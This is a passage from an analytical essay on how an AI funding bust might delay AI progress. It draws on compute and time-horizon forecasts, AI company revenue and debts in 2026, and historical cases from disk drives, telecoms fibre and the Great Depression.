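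A deeper problem is that compute grew steadily throughout the years the model draws on. The number of AI researchers and AI companies' revenue also grew roughly exponentially. When two quantities grow exponentially, their logarithms rise in proportion, so these data can't show how much compute itself contributed. That would require a period in which compute slowed sharply while everything else continued as before, and AI has not had one since 2019.

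### What researchers have measured since

Time horizons began to grow faster soon after the model's starting trend. Epoch AI found that growth in METR's measure became 40 per cent faster from October 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's early 2026 revision, puts the doubling time for models since 2024 at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50 per cent time horizon of four hours and 50 minutes, according to *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP interview with one of the METR researchers behind the measure.

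If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, that model's successors would reach tasks of a working month, about 167 hours, near the end of 2028, close to the old trend's date of 2029. If it doubles every three and a half months, they would get there around May 2027. OpenAI's planned slowdown in compute would not have begun by then, so the forecasting model would give no delay. A crash in 2027 would hardly affect that milestone either, because companies would already have the chips.

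METR now has trouble giving a precise figure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks are more expensive to test because someone has to find out how long they take a skilled person.

The faster doubling fits the model poorly, because time horizons began to grow about twice as fast while OpenAI's research compute stayed close to its old trend through 2025. Epoch AI notes that the change came when companies began to let AI models reason at length before answering and to use much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Companies may therefore have found a better use for the compute they had. That kind of gain can happen without extra money, but it may not happen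 again.

Evidence from pretraining, the first stage of training, is more striking. A model learns to predict text from a very large collection, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's record of this loss on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's note on the data, fits two straight lines to that record. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard form of the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, would have suggested a slowdown.

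The slow years raise as much doubt about the link to spending as the fast one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the models' loss, which measures their error in predicting text, barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI was spending far more on compute by the end. The models still improved a great deal, because most of the progress came from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability.

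One explanation for the sudden fall still links it to spending. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of stored-up research at once, on chips it had already bought. If so, the spending did produce progress, but late, and a crash in 2027 would have its full effect only after companies had used up the compute and ideas they already had.

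Alternatively, researchers may have learned to get much more from each chip. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who thinks that efficiency gains, rather than sheer compute, account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, companies could keep progressing for some time without adding chips. We can't tell from the loss record which explanation is right, because OpenAI's chips and methods improved together.

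The record may also exaggerate the change. The philosopher Toby Ord, cited by Mowshowitz, worries that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of code is small. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on a METR note of 5 December, says that two broader indices of capability show no such break. METR's tentative explanation for the discrepancy is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

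A model's loss measures only part of progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and stressed that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much loss leaves out by comparing freely downloadable models with the same loss. Their capability scores still rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best freely downloadable models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent.

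These measurements make the model's exact proportionality hard to believe. Capability can grow faster than the model allows when companies find a better method, and spending can outpace results for years. But spending rose throughout the period measured, so the measurements give much less reason to think that AI would keep improving at the same rate after a large cut in spending.

### When AI does some of the research

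In the model's basic version, only compute improves algorithms, so more researchers, human or artificial, would make no difference. This assumption excludes the software-only singularity that some forecasters expect, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms, the improved systems do better research, and progress speeds up without new chips. If that began before a crash, lost funding might hardly delay the technology.

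The version with staff allows a rough estimate. If compute stopped growing while AI systems quadrupled the amount of research work done each year, the time horizon would still double about every 21 months, using Whitfill and colleagues' estimates. That is a third of the historical pace, so AI systems could make up for only part of the lost compute.

Whether the process could keep itself going depends on how much further improvement each improvement produces. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. With the same estimates, those researchers would produce about 0.64 of a further doubling, which would produce 0.64 of that, and so on. The gains shrink at every step, so progress would slow down without new chips. Progress would accelerate if the figure were above 1, which could happen if each AI researcher also became more skilled, or if research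 needed less experimental compute than the estimates imply.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers another reason why chips might hold AI researchers back. Many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. A company with a fixed stock of chips could not benefit fully from such methods, or even notice some of them. Davidson thinks this is a real but small obstacle, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, at close to the scale they are using.

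AI already does a growing share of the research, but outsiders cannot tell how much it speeds up the result. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. In a short research update in METR's *Notes* in July 2026, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions this implies coding agents alone had more than doubled what individual researchers at Anthropic could do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more evidence, including confidential material. The published version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping competitors. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

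Rapid progress does not prove that AI is responsible. Many people credited Anthropic's coding agents for the faster improvement of its models since late 2025. In the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. According to METR (2026), researchers trying to isolate AI's contribution first have to estimate what human work and training compute contributed, which they can do only after a better model exists.

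The date of the crash matters a great deal. In 2023, AI systems could do almost no research, so a loss of funding would have slowed progress. By 2028 they might do most of it, but they would still need chips. A company that had lost its funding would have to choose between using its chips for research and using them to serve paying customers.

### How long a bust might delay AI

Few people have estimated how much compute a bust would remove. In a LessWrong discussion of the AI bubble, one commenter expected the models of about 2031 to use 200 to 400 times as much training compute as those of late 2025, and thought a bust might cut that by up to a factor of three. A threefold cut would still leave an increase of about 70-fold to 130-fold.

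The model works in doublings, so losing a factor of three matters less than it may seem. A 300-fold increase is a little over eight doublings, and losing a factor of three removes about one and a half of them, or a fifth of the growth. Time horizons in 2031 would be a little more than a third as long as they would be without the bust.

The delay depends on how fast compute is growing when companies try to make up the difference. On the commenter's figures, compute grows almost threefold a year on average until 2031, so companies could make up a factor of three in about a year. The commenter expected growth to slow after about 2031 to roughly the rate at which chips become cheaper. If that were 40 per cent a year, making up a factor of three would take a little over three years. AI that would have arrived in 2029 might come less than a year late, and AI that would have arrived in 2032 about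 three years late. Todd's figure of a couple of years falls between the two.

The factor of three is one person's guess. The bust could be worse, depending on which companies stopped spending, or it could be milder. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, observes that rising revenue gives AI companies more money for compute, and compute that customers pay for does not disappear when investors lose confidence.

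## The view that company revenue measures progress

Revenue pays for chips, but some forecasters also use it to judge how good AI has become. Unlike a test, revenue has no maximum score. Leading benchmarks often stop being informative within two years of release because the best models soon answer almost every question correctly, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. Revenue is also closer than any test to the economic effects that define transformative AI.

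### From revenue to a date

In August 2026, a group of forecasters added revenue to its detailed model of AI progress. The group wants to predict when AI will reach a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, at which the leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters had previously estimated the date from METR's time horizons, which required guessing how long a task AI must complete before it can replace a programmer. They came to doubt that any finite length was right.

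The revenue method starts from a capability index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The best models stood at about 161 on the index and were gaining about 15 points a year. So far, the leading AI developer's annualised revenue, meaning its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, has grown tenfold for every 15 points:

future revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained ÷ 15)

The forecasters project the index forward, convert it into revenue and guess how much revenue the leading company will have when the milestone arrives. Because their revenue forecast depends on the index and not on the date, a slowdown in data-centre building would also slow the forecast growth in revenue. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but they do not expect that pace to last. Their central estimate of current growth is five- to sevenfold a year.

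No company has yet replaced its programmers, so the revenue that corresponds to that milestone has to be guessed. The faster revenue is growing, the less a wrong guess changes the predicted date. The table starts from $80 billion, close to Anthropic's annualised revenue in late 2026, and shows how long revenue would take to reach three possible levels.

| Revenue when the milestone arrives | Wait if revenue grows sixfold a year | Wait if revenue doubles each year |
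|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 9 months | 23 months |
| $1 trillion | 17 months | 44 months |
| $3 trillion | 24 months | 63 months |

If revenue grows sixfold a year, a tenfold error in guessing the revenue at which the technology arrives moves the predicted date by only 15 months. If growth slows to a doubling each year, the same error moves it by more than three years.

The forecasters trust another new method more, one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They think it is much clearer how much uplift would correspond to the milestone than how much revenue would, because revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company sells instead of using for research.

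An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the method tracks uplift minus 1. One of the forecasters estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that the milestone requires an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. The starting value is the weak point. METR measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 in one study, though it thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated an uplift of about 4 in an April 2026 survey, and they may well have overestimated it. Reaching the milestone would take 33 months from an uplift of 1.2 and 13 months from an uplift of 4.

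When the same forecaster chose inputs for methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, all three gave about the same date, which made the forecaster somewhat more confident. This agreement deserves less weight than agreement between three independent measurements would, because one person guessed all the inputs and the methods rely on the same projection of compute and research. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but conceded that it might have leaned towards its existing views.

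### Investment and prices as forecasts

Investors also reveal what they expect by how they spend, which Sarma and colleagues call the "market weight signal". Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, which makes sense only if they expect AI to become extremely valuable. The review contrasts this with Cyc, an attempt to give computers common sense by writing it down as rules, which received about $500 million over a decade. Because Cyc was a single project, a fairer comparison is with investment in the whole expert systems industry, which was about $1 billion in 1985. Today's spending is still about 300 times as large, before adjusting for inflation.

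Sarma and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that heavy spending shows transformative AI is near. The companies that spend the most also tend to make the boldest predictions, so their spending doesn't independently confirm what they say. These companies also have few other attractive uses for so much money. Rivalry can make a company spend heavily even if it doubts that transformative AI is near. Suppose a company sees a 5 per cent chance that a competitor's AI will destroy its $2 trillion business. It could reasonably spend up to $100 billion to prevent this, and an outsider could not tell its spending from that of a company that was sure transformative AI was near.

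Valuations can be read in the same way. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very fast progress towards AI that does its own research. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a reply to it, argued that Wall Street expected a technology only about as transformative as the search engine. At the time, investors valued OpenAI at $260 billion and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that promised to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, at $32 billion. If the two had a similar chance of building it, only about an eighth of OpenAI's valuation was a bet on superintelligence, and the rest was a bet on ChatGPT becoming another Google or Facebook. If superintelligence would be worth $30 trillion to the company that built it, Safe Superintelligence's valuation implied that it had about a one in a thousand chance of doing so.

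That calculation assumes that the winner would keep most of the gains, which competition or governments might prevent. The valuations were also poor forecasts, since by late 2026 investors valued OpenAI at almost five times as much and Anthropic at about 24 times as much. The post correctly foresaw that OpenAI might turn to advertising, which ChatGPT began to carry in February 2026. But it also expected the search for profit to divert the companies from research and slow progress, and progress did not slow in 2026.

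Interest rates might reflect expectations of transformative AI regardless of which company keeps the gains. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that people who expect transformative AI soon have less reason to save, whether they expect it to make them rich or to kill them. Lenders would then demand higher real (after-inflation) interest rates. In a standard formula, expected growth is multiplied by a factor for how much less an extra dollar matters to someone richer, then added to people's impatience to give the real rate. With impatience of 1 per cent and a factor of 1, growth of 2 per cent gives a rate of 3 per cent, while growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent. When the three economists first made the argument in early 2023, long-term real rates were below 2 per cent, and they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about thirty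 years. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi later found that long-term American bond yields moved noticeably around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, but fell on average. According to the theory, investors had either lowered their expectations of growth or come to think extreme outcomes less likely. However, many other things also affect bond yields, and two years of releases is a small sample.

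### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In late 2026 the revenue of the two leading companies moved in different directions, so it is possible to check the method. Neither company's annualised revenue is audited. Some dates below are missing because the companies or their investors disclosed figures at different times.

| Date | OpenAI, annualised revenue | Anthropic, annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
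| End of 2025 | | $9 billion |
| Late May 2026 | | $47 billion |
| End of September 2026 | about $50 billion | about $71 billion |
| End of October 2026 | | about $81 billion |
| End of November 2026 | about $50 billion | |

The first two Anthropic figures come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The next two come from Anthropic's share prospectus, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*. OpenAI's November figure was about 20 per cent below the company's internal expectations, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

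OpenAI's own record of pretraining loss shows its models improving much faster after February 2026 than before, and METR reported in November that the abilities most useful for AI research were improving rapidly. A forecaster who followed only OpenAI's fortunes would have concluded that progress had stopped in the autumn. Anthropic also warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which it sets at roughly a doubling in the pace of AI progress. A company selling shares has some reason to sound impressive, but Anthropic also admitted that such a speed-up could be dangerous.

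OpenAI's revenue probably stalled because of competition. The *Journal*'s sources partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. One early tester preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, though they were very impressed by how well OpenAI's product operates a computer. Forlini also mentions well-received new models from Google and Amazon. Customers choose between the models on sale at the time, so a company can improve its product and still lose them to a rival that has improved more.

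Tracking whichever company leads, as the forecasting model does, creates the opposite problem. When customers move from OpenAI to Anthropic, the leader's revenue rises even if total spending on AI does not. Adding the two companies' revenues together removes this effect. If OpenAI's figure stayed at $50 billion through October, their combined annualised revenue rose from $121 billion to $131 billion that month. At that rate, it would grow about 2.6-fold in a year, while Anthropic's alone would grow almost fivefold. One month is too short to establish a trend, but the difference suggests that part of the leader's growth came from its rivals.

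### What the accounts can hide

Annualised revenue depends on how a company calculates it. Anthropic multiplies the past 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times a month's subscription revenue (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). Multiplying its reported revenue for the September quarter by four gives only about $68 billion, mostly because the company was growing and the two figures cover different periods. Anthropic's prospectus warns that growth will slow, possibly sharply.

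A single customer can distort an annualised revenue figure. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites an AI consultant who said a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Anthropic's models in one month. If the story is right and all of that was usage fees, the mistake alone would have added $6.5 billion to Anthropic's annualised revenue, which totalled $47 billion in late May, even though nobody needed the work.

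OpenAI declined to tell *Fortune* how it calculates its annualised revenue. In October it reported a figure of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). A forecaster using both figures to measure progress would have seen a fall of almost 30 per cent in a month. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. Futurum Group points out that Anthropic reports some sales gross where its peers report them net. When a customer buys through another company's cloud service, Anthropic can therefore count the full price, including the part the cloud company keeps.

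Losses are an even worse gauge of progress than revenue. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts that Zitron obtained (*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025*, 2026) and the *Financial Times* verified. It spent $19.18 billion on research and development, more than its revenue. Without that spending it would have lost under $2 billion, so most of the loss came from a decision to build better models.

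Reports of OpenAI's loss for the third quarter of 2026 disagree. Landymore's November article, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, puts it at more than $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion the quarter before, although revenue had grown by about 50 per cent. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, published a month later, gives $13.5 billion and doesn't explain the difference. On either figure, OpenAI's losses grew while its revenue was still rising quickly.

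*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. The company mainly blamed compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts. A company pays such prices when it needs more chips than it planned for, so this loss may reflect strong demand.

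Anthropic's net loss is even more misleading. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that the company lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Of that, $72.4 billion was an accounting adjustment that grew because investors had raised their valuation of the company.

### When prices fall faster than sales grow

Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, and the price of AI is falling fast. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. A company that pays $130,000 this year to have AI sort its customer complaints could pay about $10,000 next year for the same quality. Unless that customer finds more work for AI to do, the seller loses $120,000 of revenue because the technology has improved. Solar-panel makers had the same problem when their prices collapsed.

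If AI companies sold only work of the same quality, they would have to sell 13 times as much each year to keep revenue level, and 130 times as much to raise it tenfold. They have not needed to, because many customers buy a better model instead of buying last year's quality at a lower price. Falling prices still reduce revenue when customers upgrade. At Anthropic, for example, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to the company's accounts. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52 per cent instead of 47. Growth had been 144 per cent the quarter before, so lower prices explain very little of the slowdown.

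AI companies whose customers are satisfied with last year's quality are more exposed to cheaper competitors. In the Axios article, Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and said that some free models were as good as the paid ones. When a business switches, the AI company loses that customer's revenue, so a forecaster who measured progress by revenue would record a decline even though the work still gets done.

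Falling prices could also explain some of OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn. If prices fall 13-fold a year, they fall by about a third in two months, so customers who spent the same amount in November as in September could have bought about one and a half times as much work of the same quality. That rate is Epoch AI's estimate for the whole market, though, and OpenAI's own prices may have fallen less. Insiders told the *Journal* that customers had not increased their spending, but this could be true whether customers were getting more work for the same money or had stopped finding new uses for the models. A forecaster would need to know how much work OpenAI's models did each month to tell which was happening.

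## What outlives a failed company, and whether an AI company's failure would spread

A failed company leaves behind inventions, former employees, equipment and unpaid debts. If other firms soon take over the inventions and equipment and hire the employees, the failure will hardly delay the technology. If the unpaid debts cause suppliers and lenders to fail too, the company's failure could delay the whole field.

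### What rivals can learn from a firm that has gone

Inventions are the easiest part to trace, because applicants for American patents must list the earlier patents they know their invention builds on. In *Death Hurts, But It Isn't Fatal*, Hoetker and Agarwal (2007) used these citations to follow 5,179 disk-drive patents from 57 firms, 40 of which left the industry between 1977 and 1997. They counted a firm as leaving only if it stopped making drives, not if another firm bought it, and they excluded firms' citations of their own patents.

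Until the 40 firms left the industry, others cited their patents about as often as the survivors' patents, so leaving was a poor sign that a firm's technology had been weak. For 11 years after the application date, though, patents whose owners had left received 18 to 40 per cent fewer citations than survivors' patents of the same age. The gap then faded, and the departed firms' patents still received some citations after 20 years. Prairietek made drives for only five years, but other firms cited one of its patents 106 times in the eight years after it closed.

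The raw comparison probably overstates the loss, because the firms and periods it compares differ. After adjusting for these differences, Hoetker and Agarwal estimate a 9 per cent loss for an average patent. A simpler version of their analysis gives 6 per cent, with a margin of error wide enough that the true figure could be close to zero.

The loss of citations depended heavily on who had made the invention. After a firm left, its patents lost about another 5 per cent of their citations for each year it had been making drives when it applied for them. Patents that drew mainly on a firm's own earlier work also lost more, as did those from larger teams. Each additional inventor was associated with 3.4 per cent more citations while the firm was operating, but 1.6 per cent fewer after it left.

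Hoetker and Agarwal's explanation is that a patent describes an invention but not everything the firm did to make it work. Rivals fill in the rest by watching which projects the firm continues or drops and what it sells. Older firms have built up more habits that nobody has written down and no single employee fully understands, so rivals lose more when one closes. The fall varied with the type of patent. If other firms had ignored the patents because the failure made the technology look bad, the fall should have been the same for all of a firm's patents.

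OpenAI and Anthropic are young and develop models in large teams. In the disk-drive data, being young helped a failed firm's knowledge outlive it, but working in large teams did not. The two companies also publish little about how they train their best models. Rivals can at least read a patent, and Hoetker and Agarwal suspect that a firm's closure does more damage to unwritten knowledge than to patented knowledge.

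### Staff who take their know-how with them

Former staff could tell their new employers what the patents leave out. Disk-drive engineers changed firms so often that they were easy to hire, yet Hoetker and Agarwal found that citations to a firm's patents did not rise after it closed. This was probably because people who had worked well as a team ended up at different companies.

Employees who leave to start their own firm seem to carry more with them. Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, in *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance*, studied 40 disk-drive firms whose founders had recently left an existing one. Only four began with weaker technology than the firm their founders came from, and the 40 as a group survived at a higher rate than any other kind of newcomer. The founders of Conner Peripherals, for example, came from Seagate and Miniscribe, where engineers had developed a 3.5-inch drive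 that the companies decided not to sell.

When one parent firm scored 10 points higher than another on technology, its offspring scored only about 1.5 points higher on average. The founders had also chosen when to leave, and the firms they left were still operating. People who lose their jobs in a bankruptcy may have less time to find partners and money.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and by the autumn of 2026 its revenue was well ahead of OpenAI's. California's courts generally refuse to enforce agreements not to work for a competitor, so an AI researcher there can usually join a rival at once.

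OpenAI came close to losing nearly all its staff to Microsoft in November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to everyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned within days, so nobody found out how well the group would have worked at Microsoft. But the offer would have let the team move together, which might have preserved the kind of knowledge that scattered staff in the disk-drive industry failed to pass on.

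### Three AI start-ups that larger companies absorbed

In 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google each hired the leaders and much of the staff of a smaller AI developer and paid to license its technology, without buying the company. The payments in the table come from press reports.

| Start-up | Who moved | Payment | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, March 2024 | Two of three founders and most of about 70 staff, to Microsoft | $650 million | Turned to selling AI to businesses |
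| Adept, June 2024 | The chief executive and about two-thirds of the staff, to Amazon | $330 million | Continued as a much smaller company |
| Character.AI, August 2024 | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff, to Google | $2.7 billion | Kept its chatbot service, bankrupt in October 2026 |

None of the three was bankrupt, and Inflection had raised $1.3 billion the year before. But much like OpenAI in late 2026, they could not expect to raise enough to keep training ever-larger models. Adept said that continuing would have meant devoting much of its attention to fundraising.

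The people continued the same kind of work with more money behind them. Noam Shazeer, a founder of Character.AI, became a leader of Google's Gemini models. Adept's former chief executive ran a new Amazon laboratory that released an AI agent for web browsers in March 2025. The group that moved from Inflection to Microsoft took longer, and Microsoft released its first large model trained entirely in-house in August 2025, 17 months after hiring them.

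The models themselves mattered less, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google already had better ones or could buy access to them. Character.AI stopped training its own large models and relied more on other companies' models. A trained model is a file, so it keeps working after its makers leave, but it becomes outdated within a year or two, and replacing it takes people who can train a new one.

The three companies had only about 300 employees between them, and the buyers paid about $3.7 billion in total. OpenAI has several thousand employees, and a rival that tried to take most of them would probably face a competition inquiry. British regulators investigated even the Inflection deal, though they cleared it. These deals also happened during a boom, when large companies were competing for researchers. In a crash, the same companies might be cutting jobs.

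The buyers also avoided their targets' obligations by hiring people without acquiring the companies. A rival could hire OpenAI's staff in the same way and keep most of the company's know-how in use, while the firms that had built data centres for OpenAI went unpaid.

### Fibre, buildings and chips

Equipment can outlast the company that bought it by decades. In the late 1990s telecoms companies laid tens of millions of miles of optical fibre in the United States. Internet traffic was doubling about once a year, as the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko showed, but many believed it was doubling every hundred days, which would multiply it more than twelvefold in a year. Engineers were also learning to send many colours of light down a single strand, so each fibre could carry much more. By 2002 companies were using only a few per cent of the fibre they had laid, and the price of sending data had collapsed.

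Global Crossing, whose network linked several continents, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. A Singaporean company bought control of it the following year for $250 million, a tiny fraction of what the network had cost. The cables still worked, and their new owners could charge low prices because they did not need to recover the original investment. Google was buying up unused fibre by 2005, the year YouTube began, and Netflix started streaming films in 2007. The original investors had paid for capacity that later companies used.

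Data centres would survive a bust less well, because chips lose value much faster than fibre. If a dollar buys 40 per cent more computing each year, a chip left idle for five years could be matched by a new one costing less than a fifth as much. A telecoms company, by contrast, could leave a cable in the ground for five years and then attach better lasers to the ends. The building and its power supply would last, and they often take longest to obtain. But the hardware, which ages quickly, accounts for about 60 per cent of planned spending on AI infrastructure, according to *Portents Of Doom* (2026), a blog post that collects signs of an AI crash.

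The fibre stood idle because there was too little traffic to fill it. Chips would lose their value in the same way only if nobody wanted them. AI companies were still short of chips in the autumn of 2026, and Anthropic was paying high prices for computing power at short notice. If one AI company failed in such a market, another would probably be using its chips within weeks.

### Invention when money runs short

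The Great Depression was a severe test of whether invention survives a loss of funding. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, the economic historian Alexander Field (2003) argues that American industry made more technical progress in the 1930s than in any other decade. Manufacturers' laboratories employed about 6,300 scientists and engineers in 1927, 10,900 in 1933, when the Depression was at its worst, and 27,800 in 1940.

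These totals can't show what lost funding did, since research might have grown even faster without the Depression. About 9,000 American banks suspended business between 1930 and 1933, but some counties were hit much harder than others. *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?* (Nanda and Nicholas, 2014) compares firms with research laboratories in badly hit counties with similar firms elsewhere. Firms in the badly hit counties produced fewer and less influential patents, especially in industries that needed a lot of capital. The national loss was modest because enough research-intensive firms were in counties where the banks survived or in industries that needed less capital.

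Tania Babina, Asaf Bernstein and Filippo Mezzanotti used the same kind of comparison in *Crisis Innovation* to study independent inventors, who at the time produced more patents than companies did. The inventors' patenting fell suddenly and stayed lower in counties where banks failed. But most of the lost patents were unimportant, and total later citations to independent inventors' patents did not measurably change. Some inventors went to work for established firms, which the bank failures had harmed less.

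Frontier AI needs more capital than almost any other kind of research, so it resembles the industries that Nanda and Nicholas found suffered most. Both studies also only compare counties with each other, so if the Depression reduced research equally everywhere, that loss would not appear in either. AI companies raise money from the same few investors and bond markets, so a crash would leave no equivalent of a county where the banks stayed open. The closest equivalents would be companies that can fund research from other profits, and developers in countries with separate sources of money.

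Shared investors can spread trouble between companies that have little else in common. Richard Townsend (2015), in *Propagation of Financial Shocks*, studied start-ups outside information technology during the internet crash of 2000. Those whose venture capital funds also held internet companies had more trouble raising their next round than the others. When one start-up had several investors, the funds with the most internet holdings were the most likely to drop out, so the start-ups' own quality probably doesn't explain the result.

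### What the AI companies owe

Anthropic has promised its suppliers much more money than it has. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss*, reports that the company has committed to spend more than $500 billion on computing over roughly a decade and largely cannot cancel these commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion and the company's cash in October at $131 billion. The November listing raised about $81 billion more.

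Spread evenly over ten years, the commitments would cost Anthropic between $50 billion and $80 billion a year. Its annualised revenue in late October was about $81 billion, so the higher figure would take almost all of it and leave very little for staff. But Anthropic has more than $210 billion in hand, enough to cover the payments for two and a half to four years even if it earned nothing. The bills will probably be smaller at first, because suppliers still have to build much of the capacity.

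OpenAI has less financial room. Its spending web totaled $665 billion in June, when its revenue was already much smaller than its costs (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*). Investors valued the company at $852 billion that month, when it filed confidentially to list its shares, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. It now plans to list in 2027. If the listing slips again, OpenAI will have to ask private investors for more money, and they have just offered it less than it wanted.

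The suppliers depend on these promises too. *Portents Of Doom* quotes an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic owed about half of the $2.1 trillion of contracted future sales that four large cloud companies had reported by mid-2026. Some of those companies also own part of the customers that owe them the money:

| Supplier | What Anthropic has committed to pay it | What it has invested or promised to invest in Anthropic | Share of its contracted sales owed by OpenAI and Anthropic |
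|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | At least $13 billion, and up to $20 billion more | 51% |
| Google | About $114.5 billion | Up to $40 billion | 43% |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Up to $5 billion | 49% |
| Oracle | | | 54% |

Oracle is the most exposed of the four. OpenAI alone owed it roughly $300 billion, and Oracle has borrowed heavily to build the data centres. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have larger profits from other businesses to fall back on. Amazon has also invested in OpenAI, so it is both an owner and a supplier of the two leading AI companies.

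Suppliers' investments in their own customers can make an industry look healthier than it is. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and owns a stake that rises in value as the AI company grows, but no outside customer has paid for anything yet. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both the stake and the future sales.

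Telecoms suppliers got into this position before the crash of 2001. Lucent, which made network equipment, agreed to lend a young phone company called Winstar up to $2 billion, largely to buy Lucent's products. When Lucent stopped lending in 2001, Winstar went bankrupt within weeks. Lucent lost a customer and much of the money it had lent, and by late 2002 its shares were worth less than a dollar, down from more than $80 three years earlier.

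The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, said in June 2026 that an AI bust could disrupt credit markets as much as the 2008 crisis did, according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports the bank's reasoning that companies paid for early AI development mostly from their own funds, but their plans have come to depend on debt and on deals that mix investment with supply contracts. Companies often disclose little about the terms of these deals, and the bank thought some might have pledged the same asset to several lenders. Torsten Slok, an economist quoted in *Portents Of Doom*, estimated that AI accounted for nearly half of new bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

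Falling valuations would also reduce the investors' reported profits. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion of gains that came largely from revaluing stakes like these. Under the same accounting rule, OpenAI's shareholders would report losses if its valuation fell. It has not fallen yet. The funding round that disappointed OpenAI in late 2026 still valued it almost 50 per cent higher than in June.

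### One failure or many

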